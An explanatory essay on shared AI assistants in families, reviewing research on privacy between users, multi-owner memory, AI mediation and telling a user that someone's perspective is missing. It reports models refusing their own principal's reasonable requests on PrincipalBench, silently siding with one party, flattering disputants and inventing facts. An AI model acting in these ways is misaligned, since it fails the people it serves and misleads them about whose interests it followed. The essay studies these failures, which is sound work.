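Scheduling is the task closest to Ben's rota, and a shared assistant may do it worse than the old method. In a follow-up with four older models, the researchers kept the meetings and constraints the same but let a single organiser answer for everybody, and success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63% to 94% when it knew everyone's availability from the start. If Ben asked Ana and Carol at dinner when they were free and typed it all in himself, he might get a better rota than he would from an assistant that had to consult three people. The absolute rates are less reliable, because success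 fell by as much as 28 points when a weaker model played the employees.

All the scenes are workplaces, where people have job titles and one usually outranks another, but neither Ana nor Ben is the other's boss. Yang and colleagues say they fixed the hierarchy for the test and aren't recommending it, and they warn that relying on seniority could reinforce power imbalances. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 6.7 points worse when the person in charge had the most junior title, even though the instructions said that titles didn't matter. Nobody has checked whether models would defer to Carol because she is the mother.

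One way to stop leaks is to manage permissions with ordinary software instead of the model. In *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026), the software lists what each person may see, a separate copy of the model writes each person's reply, and a final check blocks any reply that contains a protected term. On Muses-Bench, this kept information private under every attack with all four models tested, and raised usefulness by 0.28 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

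A check for listed terms would catch "stopped her tablets", but probably not "while things settle down", which might be enough for Ben to guess the secret. Each copy of the model also sees only one person's history plus whatever is shared, so the arrangement that best protects secrets is much like having separate sessions.

### When nobody has said who comes first

Muses-Bench specified for the models who had authority. An assistant shared by a couple would often have to choose between their wishes without that information, and they might not notice how it chose.

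In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) instructed five small and mid-sized models to play two opposed characters at once, such as a buyer and a seller or a risk-taker and a cautious person. The characters had equal standing, and the instructions gave no rule for disagreements. In 45% of replies, the model followed one character and ignored the other. It compromised in 30%, answered for each separately in 23% and refused in 2%.

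Half of the replies didn't mention any tension between the two characters, and only 7% said it was impossible to satisfy both. The models could detect the tension, because they identified it 96% of the time when asked directly whether the characters were compatible. Of the compromises, 35% leaned towards one character, and in the buyer and seller conflict, 62% favoured the buyer.

The tests gave one model two roles instead of having two people type, and the models were far from the strongest available. Still, a couple who get a joint plan could reasonably ask, "Where did our wishes conflict, and whose did you follow?" The wording of the instructions may also help, since those that set out the two roles one after the other, "As A" and then "As B", produced more separate answers than those that blended them.

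Personal details can also lead an assistant to side with one person. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (Lee, 2026) tested six models on a dispute between two people who had the same eye injury and blamed each other. When the description left out their jobs, no model took a side in any of its 200 runs. When one person was a surgeon and the other a painter, Gemini 3.5 Flash blamed the painter in 146 runs, Qwen3 in 171 and Grok 4.5 in 193. The other three models almost never took a side.

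The effect of a document depended on who held it and which model was responding. In another dispute, a student and a professor each claimed that the other had struck first, and one of them had a medical report. When the student had it, GPT-5.6 Terra offered protective advice to the student alone in 130 of 200 runs. When the professor had the same report, the model advised both people in 196. When Claude Sonnet 5 advised only one person, it nearly always chose whoever held the report.

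The report always came with a visible bruise, so the test can't separate their effects. The pattern is a reason for caution if, for example, Carol tells a shared assistant that she used to be a nurse. The assistant might then treat her account of Ana's health differently, and the direction of the difference seems to depend on the model.

### An agent for each person

The family could avoid weights by giving each person an agent, an AI that acts on that person's behalf. Ben's agent would ask Ana's agent whether she can drive on Tuesday.

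An agent like this has to be loyal to someone other than the person talking to it. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests this with PrincipalBench, a set of 75 mostly commercial or workplace scenarios. In one, a woman selling a car tells her agent she would accept $12,000 but the buyer mustn't know. The agent can fail her by revealing the figure, giving in to an ultimatum, or hinting that she is keen to sell. It can also fail by refusing her own reasonable requests, such as summarising her notes.

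Nine of the 13 models failed in fewer than 20% of conversations, while GPT-5 mini failed in 54%, GPT-5 in 71% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75%. These three rarely leaked anything, but they were so cautious that they refused requests from their own principal.

Li and Shi tried to improve the models with written rules and with further training. Whenever a method reduced either leaks or refusals, it increased the other, and they argue that this trade-off is built into the problem. GLM-5.3 scored high for both privacy and usefulness on Muses-Bench, which is some reason to doubt that, though the tasks differ.

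PrincipalBench's rules also show that loyalty designed for commercial dealings might fit a home badly. The agent has to treat the other party as a stranger whose urgency is a negotiating tactic. If Ben writes that he must know by tonight who is driving their son, Ana's agent would treat that as pressure and refuse to tell him. PrincipalBench would count this as a success, because it scores loyalty to Ana and not the effect on their son. A family group thread would be even harder, because most models in MuPPET leaked more when a whole group would read the reply.

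### A memory with several owners

A shared assistant also needs a memory that keeps track of whose information is whose. Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe a system built at Microsoft that stores everyone's notes together but controls who can read them. Suppose Ana types, "I've stopped my tablets. Also, sports day is on the 12th." The system would handle her message like this:

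1. A model decides what the message calls for, which could be storing, finding, changing or deleting a note, or several of these.
2. It extracts the two facts and labels each one private or public. Its instructions treat health as private and shared events as public.
3. It looks for duplicates. It compares Ana's private note only with her other private notes, so that it can't reveal anything about Ben's.
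4. The software saves both notes with Ana as their owner.
5. When Ben asks a question, the software leaves out other people's private notes before it searches. The model answering him never receives the one about the tablets.

Only the person who created a note can change or delete it, even if it is public. If Ana deletes the note about sports day, Ben loses it too. This happens even if Ben also told the assistant the date, because the system treats his message as a duplicate and saves nothing under his name. Deleting the note doesn't affect any private note Ben made from it or any answer he has already read.

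Johnson and colleagues tested AIM on 672 messages from 93 simulated users about coding, customer support, education and travel. The best model chose the right label for 96.0% of notes. At that rate, a family with 200 notes could expect about eight wrong labels, and if one of them was on the note about the tablets, everyone could read it. Deciding what to do with a message was harder, and the best model got this exactly right for 58.8% of messages, or 70.5% after the researchers allowed for the effects of its earlier mistakes.

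In AIM, "public" information is visible to every user of the system. AIM has no label for information that Ana and Ben can see but Carol can't, although the researchers suggest adding groups later. The instructions also class individual schedules as private, so by default Ben wouldn't see which mornings Ana is unavailable, which he needs to know for his rota.

*Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) divides memory more finely, for people who use several AI agents. A note may belong to one person's work with one agent, to one person across all agents, to one agent across all its users, or to everybody. The paper also gives a useful rule that someone may read a note only if it is relevant to them and sharing it wouldn't expose the person it came from. The note about Ana's tablets is highly relevant to Ben but would expose Ana, so only she can read it.

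Their system splits each record of an agent's work into a protected part and a reusable part, and sends each part to a separate writer. The writer that receives protected material can save notes only to the memory of that material's owner. In the main tests, simulated users worked with seven agents, mostly on programming and spreadsheets, in folders where the researchers had planted private facts, such as a half-completed loan application. By the third round, agents with the best version of the memory completed 89.8% of tasks, compared with 72.0% for agents without memory.

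Planted facts turned up where other users could read them in at most 0.02% of checks. However, the agents opened the planted files in only 11% to 26% of attempts, so most of the secrets were never at much risk. Ana, by contrast, typed her secret straight into the chat. Users' preferences about documents, such as a date format, turned up in other users' memory in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks. Like AIM, the system has no setting for a household.

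### AI as a mediator

When two people are already quarrelling, a shared assistant would have to act more like a mediator. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) tested whether an AI could hold the private talks that often come before a joint meeting.

In one study, 38 students imagined a dispute with two roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty prepared for eight to ten minutes with a system based on GPT-4o, and 18 with a professional mediator. The students did not negotiate with real roommates afterwards. After preparing, both groups trusted their mediator more and were more confident of an outcome that would suit everyone. On a five-point scale, that confidence rose from 3.27 to 4.07 with the AI and from 3.18 to 3.91 with a human. Neither group felt significantly better prepared to understand the other side.

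The AI affirmed the student in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the human rate of 18.9%. Students who had talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important. Someone who cares more about every issue has less room to compromise, so the AI may have made students less flexible, although it was supposed to do the opposite.

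Bergen and Kraus rewrote the instructions to make the AI challenge vague answers and ask how the roommates might see things. With 22 new students, affirmation fell to 16.8%. Confidence in negotiating still rose, but the increase in trust was no longer statistically significant. The groups were too small to show that the AI and the professionals were equally good, and nobody tested whether the preparation led to better agreements.

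The system is designed to prepare everyone in a dispute at the same time and give a human mediator a summary of each conversation. Ana and Ben would each have a private session, much as they do now, but the mediator would read both summaries.

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested the joint conversation. Each of 164 people played a seller arguing with a buyer over a sports jersey, a refund and some angry reviews. Some had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, some had a human mediator and some had none. The human mediators were 50 people recruited online, who did not need any training.

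After the AI mediator spoke, the sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. It didn't fall significantly after a human mediator spoke. The AI suggested a trade-off, such as a refund in exchange for removing a review, at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the humans. Some evidence suggested that this produced better deals when the two sides cared about different things, but the result for their combined score fell just short of statistical significance.

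The AI mediator didn't clearly help people agree. Talks broke down in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator, but differences of that size could easily be chance. Another AI rated the emotions, and its ratings matched human ones only moderately for anger and poorly for sadness and fear.

The buyer was also always an AI, so no dispute was between two people. Both kinds of mediator could see what each side cared about most, which Ana and Ben might not want to reveal. Ana and Ben would also still have to live together if they failed to agree, while a seller who walks away from a stranger loses a small bonus.

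A trial listed by UC Irvine comes closer to a real household, because a parent and a child aged 12 to 17 must both take part. For four weeks, one group uses a chatbot at least once a week before an argument or serious discussion. The comparison group just tries to take a break first.

### ChatGPT's group chats

For a few months, ordinary couples could share a conversation with an AI. OpenAI tested ChatGPT group chats in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Thurrott (2025), and launched them worldwide about a week later, on 20 November 2025. Engadget's *ChatGPT group chats roll out to everyone* (2025) reported that up to 20 people could join one. ChatGPT followed the discussion and decided when to reply, and members could also call on it by name.

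According to OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT didn't use anyone's personal memory in these chats. If Ana and Ben had planned the school run in one, ChatGPT couldn't have drawn on what Ana had told it privately. That would have protected her secret, but ChatGPT would have had no more information about the danger than Ben did, unless she shared it in the chat.

Some couples used group chats with ChatGPT to settle arguments. Vox's *Couples are using ChatGPT as their therapist* describes a man named Sadler whose wife had put a short hangout on their calendar at a time she thought was free. He thought she was ignoring his schedule, so he opened a group chat and told ChatGPT to act as a neutral mediator. It suggested that each of them had acted logically on a different understanding, and called the quarrel "a classification problem" rather than one of respect. It proposed that they ask,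 "Is this an idea, or are we locking this in?"

Sadler compared the assistant to a trusted friend or even a therapist. His example suits a shared conversation because the couple's trouble came from a misunderstanding and neither had much to hide. But Sadler wrote the assistant's instructions, so his praise isn't independent.

The NPR reporter who brought her boyfriend David into a ChatGPT conversation was less enthusiastic, according to the account published by Michigan Public. Both of them sometimes found its feedback objective, and it defused a few disagreements. But she also found it quick to choose sides, and decided she would rather put the effort into the relationship. Faith Drew, a family therapist she consulted, called the arrangement triangulation, meaning that a couple brings in a third party to ease tension. Drew thought it could help if people asked about their own role in the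 conflict, but saw a risk that one partner would go to the AI alone and never discuss the problem with the other.

OpenAI began to withdraw ChatGPT's group chats on 9 July 2026, and since then nobody has been able to start or join one. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* (2026), people in the UK can only read their old group chats, while those elsewhere can keep writing in them for as long as messaging stays enabled. The company describes the feature as a pilot and says it is withdrawing it to simplify the product. It says it is still exploring ways to make ChatGPT more collaborative. A couple who want to start a joint conversation can still pass one phone back and forth, as Samantha and her partner did.

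## Should the AI say that someone's perspective is missing?

When a couple pass one phone back and forth, the AI gets both perspectives, but when Ben asks alone, it could tell him that it has only his. It might add a line to the school-run rota saying that it doesn't know how Ana is, or suggest that he check with her before Tuesday. This would need no linked accounts and no decision about whether to reveal what Ana had said in confidence, because the AI would rely only on what Ben had typed.

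Models seldom point out unprompted that someone's perspective is missing. The flattering model in Cheng and colleagues' live chats rarely raised the other person's point of view, and the models in Mishra and colleagues' tests rarely asked what the patient wanted. Developers could train models to point this out more often, but that would help only if it changed what Ben thinks or does, and it could hurt people in some situations.

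### Judging from one side of a story

Research on legal disputes suggests that people discount one-sided accounts far too little, so Ben may give too much weight to the AI's opinion of his quarrel with Ana, even though he knows it has heard only from him. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave students summaries of six legal cases, two of them about child custody. Some students acted as jurors, reading both sides' arguments and voting for one side. The others read neutral background, usually followed by one side's arguments, and estimated how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff.

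The researchers made it easy to correct for the missing side. They repeatedly told the students that the jurors had read both sides. Neither side's arguments added facts to those in the background, so a reader could largely guess what the other side would say. Even so, the students estimated 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading only the plaintiff's arguments and 9.5 after reading only the defendant's.

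Reading only one side's arguments also made the students slightly more confident. Each student gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the true number of votes. The ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide after one side's arguments and 11.1 after both, although the one-sided estimates were no more accurate. In a later experiment, 203 students watched actors deliver longer arguments on video, and the gap between the two one-sided estimates grew to almost five votes.

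The bias was largest when both sides had strong arguments, so it would matter more in a quarrel where Ben and Ana each have a point than in one where Ben has plainly broken a promise. The students had no stake in the cases, like the AI or a friend hearing about the quarrel. Ben does have a stake, and the experiments don't show how much that would add to the bias.

A convincing account of a quarrel is only weak evidence that the speaker is in the right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people are in the right in half of the quarrels they describe. People in the right give a convincing account 95% of the time, and people in the wrong do so 70% of the time, often because they leave things out without meaning to. Out of 200 accounts, 95 convincing ones come from people in the right and 70 from people in the wrong. A convincing account should raise a listener's estimate that the speaker is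 in the right from 50% to only 58%.

### When nobody knows that something is missing

Ben's request for a rota is a different problem because he doesn't know he lacks a fact. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, studied people in this position. They asked 1,261 US adults whether a school with a dwindling water supply should merge with another school or stay separate. The control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and only one set of three arguments, with no hint that the other set existed.

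The people with about half the information felt as well informed and as competent to decide as the control group, and they were more confident in their recommendations (71 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65). What they had read strongly influenced those recommendations. About 88% of those who read only the arguments for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of the control group and about 23% of those who read only the arguments against. All the groups thought most other people would agree with them.

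Gehlbach and colleagues then gave some of these participants the missing arguments. Most kept their first opinion, but more switched than the researchers had expected, enough for the share recommending a merger to match the control group's. Their confidence also fell slightly.

This result is encouraging for Ben's case, because he would presumably change the rota if he learned about the tablets. It is less encouraging for a quarrel, because the participants had no history with the imaginary school and nothing to lose by changing their minds. They also had no reason to suspect that the article was incomplete, so it's hardly surprising that they felt well informed. But Ben has no particular reason to suspect that his information about Ana's health is out of date either.

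### What models don't register as missing

Ben's AI will ask about Ana's health only if something leads it to treat her health as an open question. *The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) argues that models are bad at this. The name comes from the television series *Severance*, in which characters at work know nothing about their lives outside it. According to the paper, a model lacks both facts about the user, such as whether they are ill, and an inventory of the kinds of fact it is missing. It may therefore ask a user about the salary in a job offer but not whether they are caring for a parent.

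Their remedy, the Severance Schema, is a block of text in the model's instructions. It lists six aspects of the user's life and marks each one "unknown" until there is something to fill in:

- their body, including health and medication
- time, such as deadlines and their stage of life
- the consequences they face, including for money, dependants and relationships
- what happened before the chat
- the different roles they have, such as parent or patient
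- their feelings

Litvak and Liu tested it with ten invented users and 30 requests for advice. For each request, they listed in advance the facts that a good reply should use or ask about. GPT-5.2 then judged the replies. The table shows results for models that had no stored information about the user.

| Model | Relevant unknowns raised per reply, without schema | With schema | Harmful advice, without schema | With schema |
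|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.55 | 5.80 | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.76 | 3.53 | 19.0% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.97 | 4.24 | 16.3% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 2.01 | 4.15 | 17.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.75 | 4.75 | 14.3% | 10.3% |

With the schema, every model raised at least twice as many relevant unknowns. Harmful advice fell by more than half in four of the five models, but much less in Qwen3. Sycophancy fell in all five.

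Without the schema, giving the models memory in the form of a short user profile made them raise fewer unknowns than they did with no profile. They also invented facts more often, in 3.7% to 11.7% of replies, compared with 1% or less. Adding the schema to the profile reduced this to between 1.7% and 4.0%. The profiles described the user, not a partner, but something similar could happen if Ben's account memory contained the note "Ana's epilepsy is under control", because the AI might treat the matter as closed.

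A drawback of asking questions is that the user has to wait for an answer. When the models had a profile, adding the schema lowered their replies' usefulness by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The researchers then answered Claude Sonnet 4's questions and had it reply again. When it had no profile, its replies' usefulness rose by 0.27 points with the schema and fell by 0.11 points without the schema.

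The test had no real users, so it can't show whether anyone would act differently after reading the replies. Most of the models tested are also well behind current ones. The more important limit for a household is that the schema describes only the user's own life. It would remind the AI that Ben is a parent with a lot on his mind, but not that Ana might describe the week differently. A household version would need a line such as "What the other people involved would say: unknown".

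Litvak and Liu warn that a checklist of unknowns could also become a way to collect personal information, and they recommend getting the user's consent. In a household version, Ben would give the consent, but much of the information would be about Ana.

### Thinking about the other side, or asking

In their last experiment, Brenner and colleagues tried a simple correction. They gave 149 students one side of each of two legal cases. Half of the students first had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than those they had read. In this group, the gap between the two one-sided estimates was 2.7 votes, compared with 7.1 among students who went straight to their estimates.

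On average, the students who answered the question expected the missing side to be only slightly weaker, so the bias probably came from failing to consider it at all. An AI that asked Ben "How strong do you think Ana's case is?" might therefore make him less sure of his own.

Thinking about someone's view is a poor way to find out what it is. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether people understand someone better when they try to see things from that person's perspective. About two-thirds of people surveyed predicted that it would help. The experiments found no consistent improvement, and overall, trying to take the other person's perspective made people slightly less accurate.

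The final experiment involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. In each couple, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Those who used whatever strategy they liked got 4.90 exactly right on average. Those who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner, got 3.95 right. Those who spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements got 8.60 right.

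Some participants could ask about only half of the statements, and they improved only on those. People who asked didn't rate themselves as significantly more confident than the others did, so they seem not to have noticed how much asking had helped. In *Be Mindwise*, an extract from his book, Epley says that imagining the other side's view in a conflict can push opponents further apart, and he recommends asking and listening instead.

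These findings don't conflict with those of Brenner and colleagues, because the students in the legal experiments could work out most of the missing arguments from the background. A partner's opinions are harder to deduce. After the quarrel about the school pickup, Ben already knows most of the facts, including that he promised to be there and that Ana had to leave work, so a moment's thought about her side might be enough to make him apologise. But he can't work out by thinking that she has stopped taking her tablets. He would have to ask her about her health or her driving, because a conversation about Thursday probably wouldn't bring it up.

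### Warnings that people skip

People get used to warnings. If every reply about his family ended with "I've only heard your side", Ben would probably stop reading it within a week. Even a new warning may not help much. The students in the legal experiments knew they had only half the arguments, and the warning banner that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested had no detectable effect on how people judged their own conflicts.

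This is a good argument against putting the same notice on everything, but a weaker one against a specific notice that appears only when the missing information could change the advice. Litvak and Liu marked such facts in each of their test requests. For example, if someone wants to train for a marathon, a heart condition could make ordinary advice unsafe.

A rough formula can help decide when a notice is worth giving. Let *p* be the chance that the absent person knows something important that the user doesn't, *r* the chance that asking would bring it out, *L* the harm this would prevent, and *c* the cost of asking. Suggesting that the user ask is worthwhile when

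*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that Ana is unfit to drive and Ben doesn't know, and that asking her would reveal it half the time. Asking then has a 1 in 200 chance of keeping their son out of a car with an unsafe driver. It takes Ben about a minute, so the AI should suggest it. If Ben wants an idea for dinner, the AI is much more likely to be missing Ana's opinion, but the worst outcome is that she doesn't like the food, so the AI doesn't need to mention that her opinion is missing.

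### When someone wants comfort

People who write to an AI after an argument often want to feel better, as Zhang and colleagues' survey found. If Ana writes that she has been crying, and the AI replies that it has heard only one side, she could reasonably conclude that it doesn't believe her.

The AI can comfort Ana without knowing Ben's side. "That sounds like an exhausting day, and you had to drop everything" is true whether or not he had a good excuse. His missing account matters when the AI judges him, explains his motives or recommends something that affects him. If Ana asks whether he is selfish, the AI can say that one forgotten pickup isn't enough to tell.

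This distinction isn't always easy to apply. "You deserve better" sounds comforting, but it implies a judgement of Ben. A model trained to be supportive could make many such judgements without stating a verdict. The notice would then come too late, after the AI had agreed over several messages that he was the problem.

### Fairness that makes the answer worse

An AI can also be too careful about the absent person. Suppose Ana accurately says that Ben broke his promise to collect their son on Thursday, and the AI answers that there are two sides to every story and that Ben may remember it differently. Even if he does, Ana's criticism is correct, and the reply weakens it to seem fair to him. Bhattacharjee and colleagues include this "false balance toward absent parties" in their classification of sycophantic behaviour.

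False balance is easy to confuse with honest uncertainty because both make a reply less definite. To be honestly uncertain, the AI has to identify something it doesn't know that could affect the answer. It could tell Ana, "From what you've described, he should have been there. I don't know why he wasn't." The first sentence gives a clear judgement based on her account, and the second leaves open whether Ben was careless or stuck in an emergency. An AI that invents a defence for him is guessing and may well be wrong.

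Some questions don't depend on anyone's perspective. If Ana is at risk of a seizure and writes that Ben thinks she is fine to drive, the AI should still tell her not to. Giving Ben's opinion equal weight would be dangerous, because it doesn't make a seizure any less likely.

### When the absent person is dangerous

The most serious objection is that the missing perspective may be an abuser's. Suppose a woman writes that her partner reads her messages, controls her money and shouts at her when she sees friends, and asks whether she is overreacting. If the AI invites her to consider his point of view, it may repeat what he has been telling her for years. She might conclude that his behaviour is her fault, or put off getting help. If the AI suggests that she talk to him about it, he may punish her for raising the subject.

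Couple therapists face the same danger when both partners are in the room. Many therefore see each partner alone before agreeing to joint sessions, and ask about violence, threats and fear. A frightened partner may say everything is fine while the other is listening, and anything she admits could bring retaliation at home. Joint therapy can also imply that both partners share responsibility for the abuse. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline advises people not to go to couples counselling with an abusive partner.

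The formula above gives the opposite answer in this case, because asking could lead to an assault rather than just take a minute of someone's time. Information that would be well worth having in an ordinary quarrel isn't worth that risk. None of the experiments on one-sided evidence or perspective-taking was designed to study people who were afraid of each other, so their results shouldn't be applied here.

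An AI can't screen as a therapist does, because it doesn't know who is typing or whether the partner will read the chat later. But it can ask "Do you feel safe talking to him about this?" before it suggests a conversation, and not suggest one if she says no or if her messages already make clear that she is in danger. It can also tell her how to reach a domestic violence service from a phone that her partner can't check.

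An abusive person can describe himself as the victim. If the AI stopped considering the other side whenever a user mentioned abuse, he could easily mislead it and might use its replies against his partner, as some of the spouses in Dupré's article did.

The AI can reduce this risk by offering help with safety as soon as someone describes danger, without treating their account as proven or judging the absent person. If the account turns out to be misleading, telling them about a helpline will have done little harm, but calling their partner an abuser or helping them write an accusation to the partner's employer could do a great deal of harm.

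### Four replies to Ben

The AI has at least four ways to tell Ben that Ana's perspective is missing. In each example, he has asked for a rota and mentioned that her epilepsy is under control.

| Form of notice | What the AI writes to Ben |
|---|---|
| Blanket disclaimer | "Here's your rota. Please note that I've only heard your side, so it may not reflect everyone's circumstances." |
| Question about what Ana has said | "Before I write this, what has Ana said about driving this week?" |
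| Advice that depends on the unknown fact | "Ana drives on Tuesday and Thursday. That's only safe if she's taking her medication as prescribed, hasn't had a recent seizure and is medically fit to drive. If any of that has changed, someone else needs to do it." |
| Suggestion of what to ask her | "Before you settle on this, ask Ana: 'Are you OK to do the school run this week, or would you rather I found someone else?'" |

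The blanket disclaimer has the least support. It is like the reminder that failed to correct the students' estimates in the legal experiments, and it doesn't suggest anything for Ben to do. It also mentions neither driving nor medication, so he could read it carefully and still have Ana drive. It may be most useful in quarrels, because if Ben showed Ana a reply that took his side, it would at least remind them both that the AI had never heard hers.

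A question works well when Ben has left out something he knows. If the AI asks what Ana said about Thursday, he might remember to mention his promise, and the AI could then give him better advice. The question may also prompt him to think about her case, much as rating the other side's strength did for the students, although they answered a more pointed question. A question helps much less with the rota. Ana has told nobody about the tablets, so Ben would probably answer "She says she's fine", and the AI might then plan the school runs with more confidence.

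Conditional advice gives Ben his rota at once and names the fact that matters. Like any general safety advice, it doesn't expose Ana. But it relies on the AI choosing the right conditions, and Ben would soon stop reading a long list carefully. He also already believes the conditions hold. Like the people who read half of the article about the school, he feels adequately informed and may see no reason to check.

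Suggesting a question is the only one of the four approaches that could get Ben a fact that neither he nor his AI has. The experiment with couples supports it more strongly than any of the others, but those partners were discussing opinions on everyday matters and had little reason to hide them. Ana does have a reason, so she might say that she's fine, and Ben would then have false reassurance from the person he trusts most on the subject.

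The wording of the suggested question can make it easier for Ben's partner to be honest. "Have you been taking your tablets?" sounds like a check on her, and she would have to confess or lie. The question in the table lets her say "Could you find someone else?" without explaining why, which would keep their son safe and her secret private. The wording also matters because the AI can't tell from Ben's message whether he is kind or controlling, and a controlling partner could use a suggested question about her medication as an excuse to interrogate her.

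For a decision with a serious risk, the best reply would probably combine the last two. The AI would write the rota, say that it depends on Ana being fit to drive, suggest that Ben ask her, and offer to include a backup driver. For the quarrel about Thursday, asking about her side is probably enough. None of the experiments compared these four replies, so this ranking is based on evidence from students, couples and simulated users. A direct test would give people the same rota with different notices and record how many spoke to their partner.

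### What the AI can truthfully say it has heard

The AI can say "I've only heard your side" because it can see who has contributed to the conversation. To say "Ana has also talked to me," it would need access to Ana's sessions, which separate accounts don't provide.

If a company linked the accounts, the second sentence could betray a confidence even if the AI repeated nothing Ana had said. Ben would learn that she had asked for advice about something that concerned him. If he had just mentioned her epilepsy, he might guess that it was the subject. Under the theory of contextual integrity, the fact that Ana consulted the AI is itself information about her, and she shared it only with the AI.

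Ben might ask, "Has Ana talked to you about this?" If they have separate accounts, the best answer is that the AI can't see anyone else's conversations. It should give that answer whoever asks and whatever the subject. If it replied "no" to some people and "I can't discuss that" to others, the second reply would imply a yes. It also shouldn't guess, because a model might invent a plausible account of what Ana had told it, even with no record of her.

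Even "I've only heard your side" isn't always true. On a shared account, the memory may also hold things that Ana typed. If he pastes in her text messages, the AI has seen some of her words, but only the ones he chose. A more accurate notice would be "I'm going by what's in this conversation and what's saved on this account, and I can't always tell who wrote it." That is clumsy, and most people don't need it for most questions, but the shorter version could mislead a couple who share an account about what the AI is drawing on.

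### What developers say they want

In August 2025, OpenAI said that if someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through by asking questions and weighing the pros and cons, rather than give them an answer. This is close to the second form of notice. The purpose was to leave a major personal decision to the user, which is different from being fair to the boyfriend, although good questions could do both.

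OpenAI has since revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) organises the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the value of care includes "attending to the circumstances of those affected". Minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and supporting human agency means helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves.

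These values seem to favour giving Ben a conditional rota. He gets what he asked for, the AI considers what could happen to Ana and her son, and he learns what he needs to check. The values are harder to apply when the people affected want opposite things. If Carol asks for help persuading Ana to move home, being faithful to Carol's intent means helping her do that, but attending to Ana's circumstances might mean first asking what Ana wants.

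Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that in many of the new examples several considerations already point to the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The Model Spec also describes a goal, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

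Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, deals more directly with people who aren't users. Claude acts on behalf of its principals, but it should still care about the interests and wellbeing of others. When negotiating for someone, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests.

By the same reasoning, Claude wouldn't have to argue Ana's case when Ben asks about their quarrel, but it shouldn't make things up about her or ignore an obvious danger to her. Ana is in a weaker position than the other party in a negotiation, though, who can read the offer and object to it, because she won't see the rota until Ben has already planned the week around it.
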